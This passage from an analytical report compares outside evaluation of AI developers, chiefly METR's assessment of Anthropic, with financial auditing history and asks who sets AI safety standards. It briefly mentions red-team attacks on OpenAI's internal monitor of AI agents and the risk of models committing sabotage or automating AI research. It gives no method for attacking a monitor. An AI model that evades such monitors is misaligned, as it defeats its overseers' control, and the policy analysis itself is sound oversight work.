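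In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both judgements depend heavily on internal evidence, most of which readers can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

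Anthropic also removed a question from the investigation midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

But the access did reveal something missing from Anthropic's public documents. The public version of the August risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly be above two overall. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate but gave readers little indication of how close to two it was. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from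 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, though they thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What a financial auditor would have had to report

METR has never claimed that this work is an audit, so auditing rules don't apply to it. They are still a useful comparison, because they are the product of long experience with clients who limit what an auditor can see. Here is roughly how a financial auditor would have had to treat each limit:

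| Limit | Engagement | What an auditor would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The only evidence on some points is the developer's written word | GPT-5, 2025 | Look for other evidence and, if there is none, qualify the opinion or decline to give one on anything material |
| The evaluators see only the developer's own report | October 2026 review | Decline to give an opinion on whether the report is accurate |
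| The developer can edit the text or veto publication | Mythos 5.1 summary; October 2026 review | Refuse edits to the opinion, though a client can often keep a voluntary report to itself |
| The developer drops a planned check | November 2026 assessment | Accept the change only with a reasonable justification, and give no opinion on the dropped subject |
| The developer can decline individual requests | November 2026 assessment | Decide whether the missing evidence is material, and if so, qualify the opinion or decline to give one |
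| The developer redacts evidence that the evaluators have seen | November 2026 assessment | Usually nothing |

METR saw the redacted evidence and used it to reach its conclusions, so the redactions in the last row aren't a scope limitation, despite the attention they drew. Auditors' reports don't normally include bank statements or customers' letters either. For an auditor, the dropped check on compute was the more serious restriction, because METR couldn't finish gathering the evidence for it.

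Redactions do more damage in AI than in accounting, though. Readers can trust a clean audit opinion without seeing the evidence because other people can check the auditor. In the US, the PCAOB inspects a selection of audit firms' working papers and can penalise the firms for bad work. Accountants also broadly agree on how to verify a bank balance. No inspector reads METR's working papers, and there is no agreed method for measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

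Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a related argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), six weeks before the assessment came out. She thinks talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature for the risk that people lose control of AI, because companies' claims about that risk are too vague to confirm or refute and the science is too young for anyone to accept an expert's verdict on trust. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other developers can copy what works and independent scientists can draw their own conclusions. Publication would also expose evaluators who do poor work or are too lenient with the company.

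Her argument is convincing for open scientific questions like the one METR studied. It is weaker for narrow claims, such as a claim that a filter ran without interruption from January to June. An auditor can settle that from the operating logs, and most readers would gain little from seeing the logs themselves.

### Access terms at the main developers

Anthropic describes the access of METR's embedded team as "employee-like" and says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The team received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

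"Employee-like" access is less precise than it sounds, because employees can't usually open every file in a company either. The important question for an auditor is who decides which requests to refuse. In the assessment published in November, Anthropic could decline individual requests, although Brinsa says the access exceeded METR's expectations. Anthropic's power over publication has since narrowed, because it had the power to veto the review of 20 October but can't veto the embedded team's reports.

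OpenAI gave outsiders a narrower task. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR hasn't verified this.

The four companies in the pilot behind METR's Frontier Risk Report, including Google and Meta, gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning traces. METR had deeper access to models than in its autumn assessment at Anthropic, but only from 16 February to 16 March. METR's list of past partners includes these four companies and Amazon, but not SpaceX's AI division.

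| Developer | Outside access in 2026 | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded METR team with internal tools; interviews and internal data in the November assessment | Could decline requests during that assessment; can require some redactions |
| OpenAI | METR's pilot; three weeks of attacks on its internal monitoring; embedded assessors announced in November | The three-week exercise covered one system, and METR hasn't verified the fixes |
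| Google | METR's pilot, with top internal models and raw reasoning | One month |
| Meta | METR's pilot, with top internal models and raw reasoning | One month |
| SpaceX | None listed by METR | Not applicable |

These arrangements are voluntary, and most involve the same small nonprofit. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would be especially useful here. If a second team ran the same tests at Google and Anthropic, readers could compare the two companies without first comparing the terms of their arrangements.

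### Leaks, rivals and secure access

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what evaluators see. Anthropic says some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details about compute and training. Charnock and colleagues give more specific examples. An evaluator who studies a safety filter learns how to get around it. Someone with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities it returns. Evaluators who work with several developers can unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safety training to plan a cyberattack. Supervising visiting evaluators also takes staff away from other work.

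Outside attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up substantial credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. A nonprofit that held the weights of several leading models would attract much more capable attackers.

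Other industries manage similar risks by controlling outsiders' access. Charnock and colleagues mention document rooms on the company's premises, accounts that expire automatically, staff vetting, confidentiality agreements and logs of every file a visitor opens. A developer can also offer an interface that lets evaluators run grey-box or even some white-box tests without downloading the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably deal with most of the risk. A company that already trusts hundreds of its own engineers with its secrets could probably also trust six vetted visitors using company laptops.

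However, working on-site can let the developer watch what the evaluator does. If the developer logs every file that an auditor opens, it can see what the auditor suspects. It may also see the test questions, and could then train the next model to answer them. For this kind of reason, UK AISI wants developers to guarantee that they won't log its tests, but that is another promise the evaluator can't easily check.

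Mutual privacy methods are meant to protect both sides. One method uses a secure enclave, which is a sealed-off part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. An evaluation could work like this:

1. The two sides agree on a small program that will run the test and report only the final scores.
2. The enclave produces a cryptographic proof that it is running that exact program, and each side checks it.
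3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test inside the enclave, releases the scores and deletes everything else.

The evaluator never obtains the weights, and the developer never sees the questions. The enclave can also publish a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights do. An evaluator could later compare it with the fingerprint of the model customers use, to check that the developer didn't submit a safer version for testing.

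Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a developer prove a statement about a calculation without revealing the data behind it. For example, a developer might prove that a published score came from a particular model while keeping the model secret.

Neither method is ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues say these tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate, and enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Both methods are also better suited to tests than to investigations. A program that reports only scores can't help an evaluator trace the source of a strange answer, and evaluators can't use an enclave to interview staff.

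### Making redactions easier to trust

Secure access helps an evaluator see more, but it doesn't determine what they may publish. Anthropic described its redactions in the November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, since an estimate of how much a company has gained from better algorithms could show its rivals where to look for similar gains. But the reason is also very broad, because almost any detailed evidence about how a company speeds up its research could help a competitor do the same. The case for removing evidence therefore gets stronger as the evidence becomes more informative.

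The AI Evaluator Forum's terms for embedded evaluators might not have changed the outcome, because Anthropic could argue that most of this material was intellectual property.

METR's main defence against redactions was to disclose them. It had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore know roughly what kinds of evidence are missing, which is much better than not knowing that anything is missing, but they can't tell how strongly that evidence supports the estimate.

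An evaluator can also give an opinion on the redactions. METR (2025) compared the full text of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, with the public version. It found that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked. In its updated review of the February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence the report relied on. Anthropic had not asked for comments on any specific redactions.

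METR isn't the ideal judge of redactions in its own reports because, as it acknowledges, criticising them could affect its future access to companies. A second evaluator who was cleared to read the full report but had no part in the original work could judge whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion and whether each redaction was necessary. The developer would have to show its secrets to a few more people, but not to its rivals.

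### Researchers without an invitation

All of these evaluators work with the developer's consent. Other researchers test models through ordinary accounts without asking the developer. They have no special access to lose, which gives them a kind of independence that invited evaluators lack. But developers' terms of service commonly prohibit attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which is what red-teamers do. A researcher who finds a weakness may lose the account or, at worst, be sued.

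In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed two protections called safe harbours. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue people who do good-faith research and report their findings responsibly. A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts from suspension. The technical one is harder to run, because a developer's systems can't easily distinguish a researcher who asks for a nerve agent recipe from a criminal who does. One solution is for an independent body, such as a university, to vet researchers in advance, so that the developer can't choose only the friendly ones.

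US law offers partial protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime statute. But companies can still sue, and "security research" may not include testing whether a model gives worse medical advice to some groups of people.

The Wirecard case shows why it is worth protecting investigators whom a company did not invite. Financial Times journalists published evidence of suspicious accounting at Wirecard while EY was still approving its accounts. In 2019, Germany's financial regulator filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists.

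However, the journalists had whistleblowers and leaked documents, while an AI researcher with an ordinary account has only the released product. Filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and request limits may leave the researcher with too few answers for a reliable result. The tests also come too late to affect the decision to release the model. A safe harbour would let more people search for weaknesses, but it wouldn't give them the training logs.

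## What happens when the audited party sets the standard

Even an independent auditor with full access can mislead users if the standard leaves out the problem they care about.

### Five marks of suitable criteria

The assurance standard ISAE 3000 requires criteria to have five characteristics. The table summarises ICAEW's definition of each and gives an example of how it could be missing. In the examples, a developer claims that its filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons.

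| Mark | What it requires | A criterion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The criteria help users make their decisions | The developer counts how many of its staff have had training on the filter |
| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing that could change the conclusion | The test covers only requests in English |
| Reliability | Similarly qualified auditors would get reasonably consistent results | The filter must "perform well" |
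| Neutrality | The conclusions are free from bias | The success rate includes harmless requests, so it is always high |
| Understandability | The conclusions are clear | The result is a technical score that users can't interpret |

Suppose people send the filter 1,000 dangerous requests, 800 of them in English (all numbers here are invented). The filter blocks 99% of the English requests but only 30% of the others. The developer's standard requires it to block at least 95% of dangerous requests in English, so an auditor who tests it correctly will report that it passes. Yet 148 requests get through, 140 of them in other languages, and anyone who learns of the gap can exploit it by translating their request.

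A careful reader of the auditor's report might notice the words "in English", but would find it much harder to notice that a test is missing, especially one they have never heard of. So completeness is the easiest of the five marks for a company to get wrong without anyone objecting.

### The Royal Mail's secret reserves

In 1931 a London jury had to decide whether accounts that followed common practice could be criminally false. The Royal Mail Steam Packet Company led one of the world's largest shipping groups, which had struggled throughout the 1920s. The company and its subsidiaries together lost £804,663 in 1926 and £630,309 in 1927, but the company kept paying dividends.

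It did so by drawing on secret reserves. In better years it had set money aside, some of it for wartime taxes, and had not disclosed all of these reserves to shareholders. Its chairman, Lord Kylsant, now transferred increasingly large sums from them to help pay the dividends. The auditor, H. J. Morland of Price Waterhouse, knew about the transfers. The published accounts mentioned them only as "adjustment of taxation reserves", and few shareholders could have guessed from this that the company was losing money.

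Many respectable companies kept secret reserves. Defenders thought it prudent to save in good years and draw on the savings in bad ones, without alarming shareholders or informing competitors. Even an accountant who testified for the prosecution agreed under cross-examination that there was a case for using such reserves without telling shareholders.

The prosecution charged both men over the annual accounts, and Kylsant also over a prospectus issued to investors in 1928. The jury acquitted both on the accounts but convicted Kylsant over the prospectus, and he received a one-year prison sentence. According to *The Kylsant Case*, a newspaper report from that August, the judge said that many companies of high standing had followed the practice but that it was open to serious abuse.

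The acquittals don't show that the jury thought the accounts were fair, because the charge required an intent to deceive. But Morland could point to a custom that allowed what he had approved. Companies and their accountants had developed that custom, and the shareholders it left uninformed had no say in it.

Parliament was slow to replace the custom with a rule. Hansard (1931), the record of its debates, shows that an MP asked in March for a form of auditor's certificate that would protect the public. In December, after the trial, another MP asked the government to define accountants' duties on secret reserves more clearly. Hansard also shows that the government had noted the suggestion for the next time it amended company law. The change did not come until 1947, when a new Companies Act made it an offence to hide the use of such reserves.

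### Who writes the rules for American accounts

Financial auditors use two sets of standards. Accounting standards specify how a company should report a transaction, so they supply the criteria for the audit. Auditing standards specify how the auditor should check the report. In the United States, responsibility for setting both has moved away from the people they govern, but this happened about 30 years earlier for accounting standards.

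Before the 1930s, American companies largely chose their own accounting methods. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress created the SEC and gave it the power to set accounting rules for listed companies. The SEC mostly left this job to the accounting profession. A committee of the American Institute of Accountants began issuing bulletins on accounting practice in 1939, and the Accounting Principles Board replaced the committee in 1959. Members of both bodies kept their regular jobs, many of them at accounting firms. Critics thought both bodies were too slow and too close to the firms' clients.

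The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) took over in 1973. Its seven full-time members had to cut ties with their previous employers, and a foundation separate from the profession's institute oversaw the board.

The accounting profession continued to write its own auditing standards until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the PCAOB responsible for the standards used in audits of listed companies. No more than two of the PCAOB's five members may be qualified accountants, and the SEC must approve its standards. The act also required listed companies to pay a fee towards FASB's budget, which had partly depended on donations from companies and accounting firms.

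None of this applied to privacy, where a regulator could require an audit without having any criteria to attach to it.

### Facebook's nine assertions

In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about the privacy of their information. The final order (FTC, 2012) required Facebook to create a comprehensive privacy programme. An independent professional had to assess the programme at the start and then every two years, using procedures and standards "generally accepted in the profession". An FTC official said the agency didn't want an auditor who would "just rubber stamp their procedures".

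Facebook hired PwC, the successor to the Royal Mail's auditors. Facebook (2013) told the FTC that, for the first assessment, 13 people spent 15 weeks at its headquarters and held more than 65 meetings. PwC's opinion was narrower than this effort suggests. PwC judged Facebook's privacy controls, the procedures meant to protect users' information, against "Company-specific criteria". It found them effective "based upon" the programme that Facebook's managers had described in their own statement. PwC also disclaimed responsibility for whether Facebook complied with privacy law.

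Facebook (2015) later described the programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. It said it had based them on the accounting profession's ten privacy principles, which cover matters such as consent and disclosure to third parties. But Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, says that Facebook's checklist bears no resemblance to those principles. Readers can't easily settle the question, because the public versions of the assessments are heavily redacted.

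Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, explains how such a checklist could satisfy the order. The profession's rules recommend its privacy principles but don't require them, so an assessor who ignores them still follows generally accepted procedures. The order therefore imposed an outside standard for how PwC worked but not for what Facebook had to achieve. Gray quotes a security expert who compares a similar certificate to a successful "high-jump over a bar of their own design".

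PwC's assessment also left out companies that Facebook had bought but ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own privacy controls. When the FTC asked about this in 2015, PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook passed it on to the FTC.

Meanwhile, the developer of a quiz app had collected the personal data of millions of Facebook users, the people who took the quiz and their friends, and passed it to a political consultancy called Cambridge Analytica. Facebook knew by 2015, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. PwC's next assessment covered February 2015 to February 2017 and again found the controls effective. The public version has 54 pages, more than half of them fully redacted, and doesn't make clear whether Facebook had told PwC about the transfer, according to the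 Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018).

The main failure was a lack of access if Facebook didn't tell PwC about the incident, and may have been a lack of independence if PwC knew and kept quiet. But the criteria could also have allowed PwC to approve the controls even if it knew. For example, a rule that developers must agree to protect users' data can work as written even when a developer breaks the agreement. Gray cites a former employee who said he had tried in 2011 and 2012 to persuade senior executives to use Facebook's contractual right to audit developers. She also points out that Google's first assessment under a similar order covered the period of an FTC privacy case against the company, but the public version never mentions the case.

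PwC faulted Facebook's privacy controls even though Facebook had written the criteria. In June 2019 PwC gave Facebook an unfinished report that criticized the design of the company's control for handling privacy incidents, including misuse of data by third parties. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC would have concluded that the controls were not effective enough if it had completed the work. By then the scandal had been public for more than a year and the FTC was investigating. PwC could have objected to the design earlier, but it had little reason to under those criteria.

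In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, which the FTC (2019) called a record, to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. The settlement also required assessors to gather facts and run tests themselves, and not to rely primarily on managers' assertions.

The FTC could have taken more control of the criteria from the start. Gray notes that in 2011 the US health department hired the accounting firm KPMG to develop a protocol for auditing healthcare providers' compliance with privacy law. In a 2017 case against another company, Upromise, the FTC required advance approval of both the assessor and the design of the assessment. Gray thinks the FTC would have needed extra money from Congress to develop a full protocol, but approving the criteria for a few very large companies would have cost much less.

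### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse in September 2008 deepened the financial crisis, did have to follow outside criteria, but it used one of FASB's rules to make its debts look smaller.

Banks often borrow cash for a few days through a repurchase agreement, or repo. The bank hands over securities such as government bonds, receives cash, and promises to buy the securities back. This is effectively a loan, and banks normally record it as one. But under SFAS 140, a standard that FASB issued in 2000, a bank could record a repo as a sale if it had given up control of the securities.

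The test of control depended partly on collateral. Under FASB's guidance, a bank clearly kept control if the cash it received was worth about as much as the securities, typically within 2%. Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds, or $108 of shares, for every $100 of cash, hence the name Repo 105. It reasoned that $100 wasn't enough to buy replacements for $105 of bonds, so it no longer controlled them and could record a sale.

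Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, the official investigation of the bankruptcy, uses a simplified example to show the effect on leverage, which is the ratio of a bank's assets to its shareholders' capital:

1. Lehman has $800 billion in assets and $27 billion in capital, so its leverage is about 30.
2. Just before the quarter ends, it exchanges $50 billion of securities for cash and records a sale. Its total assets stay the same, and it records no new debt.
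3. It uses the cash to pay off other debts. Assets fall to $750 billion and leverage to about 28, which is what investors see in the quarterly report.
4. A few days later, Lehman borrows money to buy the securities back, and its assets return to $800 billion.

Investors were worried about banks' leverage at the time, and Lehman used the technique more as the pressure grew. The figures below use Lehman's preferred measure, net leverage, which leaves out some types of assets.

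| End of quarter | Repo 105 transactions | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman paid more for Repo 105 than for ordinary repos with largely the same lenders, and Valukas found few, if any, documents from the time that gave a reason for using it other than managing the balance sheet. In April 2008 Bart McDade, a Lehman executive who soon became its president, called it "another drug we r on". Lehman had an internal quarter-end cap of $25 billion on these transactions but exceeded it by about $25 billion in each of the first two quarters of 2008.

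To be accounted for as a sale, the transaction also had to be a sale in law. No American law firm would give Lehman an opinion that it was, so Lehman relied on one from the London firm Linklaters under English law and ran the transactions through its London subsidiary. According to the ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says*, there is no suggestion that Linklaters acted contrary to English law.

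Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young (now EY), reviewed Lehman's policy on Repo 105 but didn't check whether actual transactions complied with SFAS 140 or consider their volume or timing. Yet according to one of its own audit papers, a change of 0.1 in net leverage was usually material, and Repo 105 changed it by 1.7 to 1.9. In June 2008 a Lehman employee, Matthew Lee, told the auditors about the $50 billion. The auditors met the board's audit committee the next day and didn't mention it.

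Valukas did not decide whether Lehman had complied with SFAS 140. He thought compliance didn't affect whether there was a case to bring, because American courts have held that accounts can follow specific rules and still mislead investors. He found enough evidence to support claims against several executives and a malpractice claim against Ernst & Young. One former director, Henry Kaufman, told him that a change of about two points in net leverage wasn't significant. But Lehman had also stated in its accounts that it treated repos as loans, which was untrue of $50 billion of them.

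FASB's guidance described collateral of up to 102% as clearly a loan, so Lehman could choose 105% and argue that it had made a sale. A vaguer rule would have been harder to exploit this way, but two honest auditors might have applied it differently, which would have made it less reliable in ISAE 3000's sense. In 2011 FASB removed the collateral test from its assessment of control, which closed the loophole for every company that used its standards.

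### Lobbying and the limits of outside authorship

Companies can lobby the people who write a standard even when they can't write it themselves. In the early 1990s FASB proposed that companies treat employee stock options as an expense, which would have reduced their reported profits. Many companies objected, especially in technology, and in 1994 the Senate passed a resolution against the plan by 88 votes to 9. FASB backed down and let companies disclose the cost in a note. It didn't make the expense compulsory until 2004, after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

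Audit firms lobby too. Gray says that PwC, which relied on company-specific criteria at Facebook, submitted comments seeking to weaken the part of ISAE 3000 that rules out such criteria when they produce a misleading report.

A standard written by an outside body may still reflect the interests of the companies it governs, but it has some advantages over one that a company writes for itself. FASB publishes its proposals and the comments it receives, so outsiders can see who asked for a change and object to it. A company that is about to fail the standard also can't relax it on its own, and investors can compare the company with competitors that follow the same standard.

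These protections work best when one company wants an exception and others have a reason to oppose it. They are weaker when a whole industry wants the same thing, as with stock options, or when only the industry has the expertise to write the standard. No standard-setter can foresee every transaction, either. Auditors therefore also need a general duty to object when a report misleads its readers, even if it passes every specific test. Someone also has to check that auditors carry out this duty.

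## Who writes the standards for AI safety claims

AI has no equivalent of FASB. An auditor judging whether a model is safe enough to release would mostly have to use the developer's own safety framework, which the developer can rewrite. Outside bodies have begun to set rules for how to test a model and what a framework should contain, but they leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

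### Three frameworks and who can change them

Anthropic has four thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. They cover models that could:

- help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons
- replace the few experts who can develop new types
- commit sabotage from a trusted position, making a later catastrophe much more likely
- automate research, including research on AI itself

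OpenAI checks whether its models reach "High" or "Critical" capability in dangerous areas, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels" and sets lower alert thresholds to detect when a model is getting close to one. In 2025, Google reported that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an alert threshold after improving at cyberattack tasks (Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*).

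| | Anthropic (July 2026 version) | OpenAI (April 2025 version) | Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| Who decides whether a model has reached one | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | Internal governance bodies |
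| Who can amend the framework | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the same group | Google DeepMind |
| An example of an amendment | Narrowed the threshold for automated AI research | Stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about similar risks within six months. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning. Google DeepMind then added a threshold for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. If both companies built a model that was extremely good at manipulating people, an auditor might have to report a problem at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

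Anthropic publishes the most detailed record of its amendments, some of which followed a failure to meet the old text. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the deadline to six months. The company said the extra time would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing, which is a sensible reason. But an evaluation that took five months would have breached the old policy and would comply with the new one.

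The complete rewrite of February 2026 mattered more. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

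This argument is a good reason to want common rules, because a rule that bound every developer wouldn't put the careful ones at a disadvantage. It is also an admission that competition affects how strict a company's own standard can be. Anthropic reaches much the same conclusion, writing that it is probably best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate.

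### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

A developer whose models speed up its own research could soon have much more dangerous models, perhaps before anyone has worked out how to control them. Anthropic's threshold is meant to detect the start of that process. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic has crossed it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. Dramatic acceleration has three conditions:

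1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that automated research is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than, say, more staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

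Double the rate means that developers make as much progress in one year as they previously made in two. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power each triple a developer's effective resources in a normal year, so together they multiply them by nine. At double the rate, the yearly multiple would be 81 (9 × 9), not 18.

Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the pace at which a company improves its models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But METR estimated that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for the computers to run it.

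Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February. In April it clarified that the doubling applied to AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. The July amendment covered the case in which AI tools greatly speed up progress, but only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the overall pace might stay the same.

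The table shows how much depends on the comparison. The old rate of progress is 1 in every row. The figures in the middle row come from METR's central estimates for October, and the rest are invented.

| Scenario | Rate without AI's help | Actual rate | Actual rate ÷ rate without AI | Actual rate ÷ old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| METR's estimates | 1.2 | 2 | 1.7 | 2 |
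| AI causes the whole increase | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would be 1.2. Read literally, the policy requires a doubling on both comparisons, so only the last row meets the first condition. But someone could argue that METR's row qualifies too, because the second condition requires only that automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. Adding that condition would be odd if the first already required AI to account for the whole doubling.

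METR's estimates are too rough for this calculation to show that Anthropic was below the threshold. Two competent auditors could reach different verdicts from the same numbers, so the criterion falls short on reliability, one of ISAE 3000's five requirements.

### The disagreement over whether Anthropic had crossed it

In August, Anthropic reported that it had not reached the threshold, though it was less confident than before, according to SiliconANGLE. It told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. On 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it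 expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

The two sides disagreed little about the facts. Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

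Some facts are still uncertain, as METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows. Anthropic had also gone through a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was. More data could narrow METR's range, but the two sides could agree on every number and still disagree about the threshold, for three reasons.

METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its average from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy's baseline is the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI, which may have been faster than that average. News coverage was even vaguer about the comparison. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was working about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

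The policy doesn't specify how likely a doubling has to be before it counts. Anthropic's best guess in August was slightly less than a doubling, so it said it hadn't crossed the line. METR thought it plausible that it had. Without a specified probability, these statements can both be true. For an early warning, it would make sense to act well before the probability reached 50%.

In July, the policy already counted expected progress, so a company could cross the threshold before its research had sped up by a factor of two. Saying that the speed-up has "not yet" reached two doesn't settle whether the company expects it to. The policy also sets no date by which the expected doubling must happen. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A company just below two that expects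 to keep accelerating would presumably expect to pass it fairly soon. An auditor would therefore want to see Anthropic's internal forecasts from August, to find out what changed by November.

Anthropic's own judgment also affects how much outside scrutiny it must accept. The policy requires a full external review when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the research threshold. Anthropic's executives, board or Trust also decide whether the redactions are significant. METR did review the August report, but under the same rule a company could avoid a compulsory review by concluding that its model was still below the threshold.

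Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan for this stage includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports. The stricter industry recommendations include security against the best-resourced attackers, but Anthropic has not promised to follow them on its own. It commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. The November announcement was therefore less of a sacrifice than it might sound, though Anthropic still deserves credit for applying its own wording against itself.

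Anthropic's successive verdicts are also hard to compare. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes to the thresholds for both automated research and novel biological and chemical weapons since the previous report, so "not crossed" in February and "not crossed" in August refer to different tests. When an accounting rule changes, listed companies usually restate the earlier year's figures under the new rule. Anthropic could similarly give its verdict under both versions whenever it amends a threshold.

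An outside body could also write a tighter version that names the index of progress, the baseline period, the required probability and how far ahead to look. But a precise threshold can be gamed, as Lehman Brothers showed with Repo 105. If the verdict depends only on whether a number is above or below two, a developer has a strong incentive to find a reasonable method that gives 1.97. Requiring developers to publish the estimate and its range along with the verdict would weaken that incentive.

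### Standards for testing a model

The AI field has made more progress on how to test systems than on what results they must achieve. These are separate in drink-driving enforcement, where a technical standard can cover how police measure the alcohol in a driver's breath, but a law has to set the legal limit. OpenAI's testing playbook of May 2026 and the guidance that an international network of governments published in July are both about how to test.

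The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who run automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. Its guidance covers the following steps:

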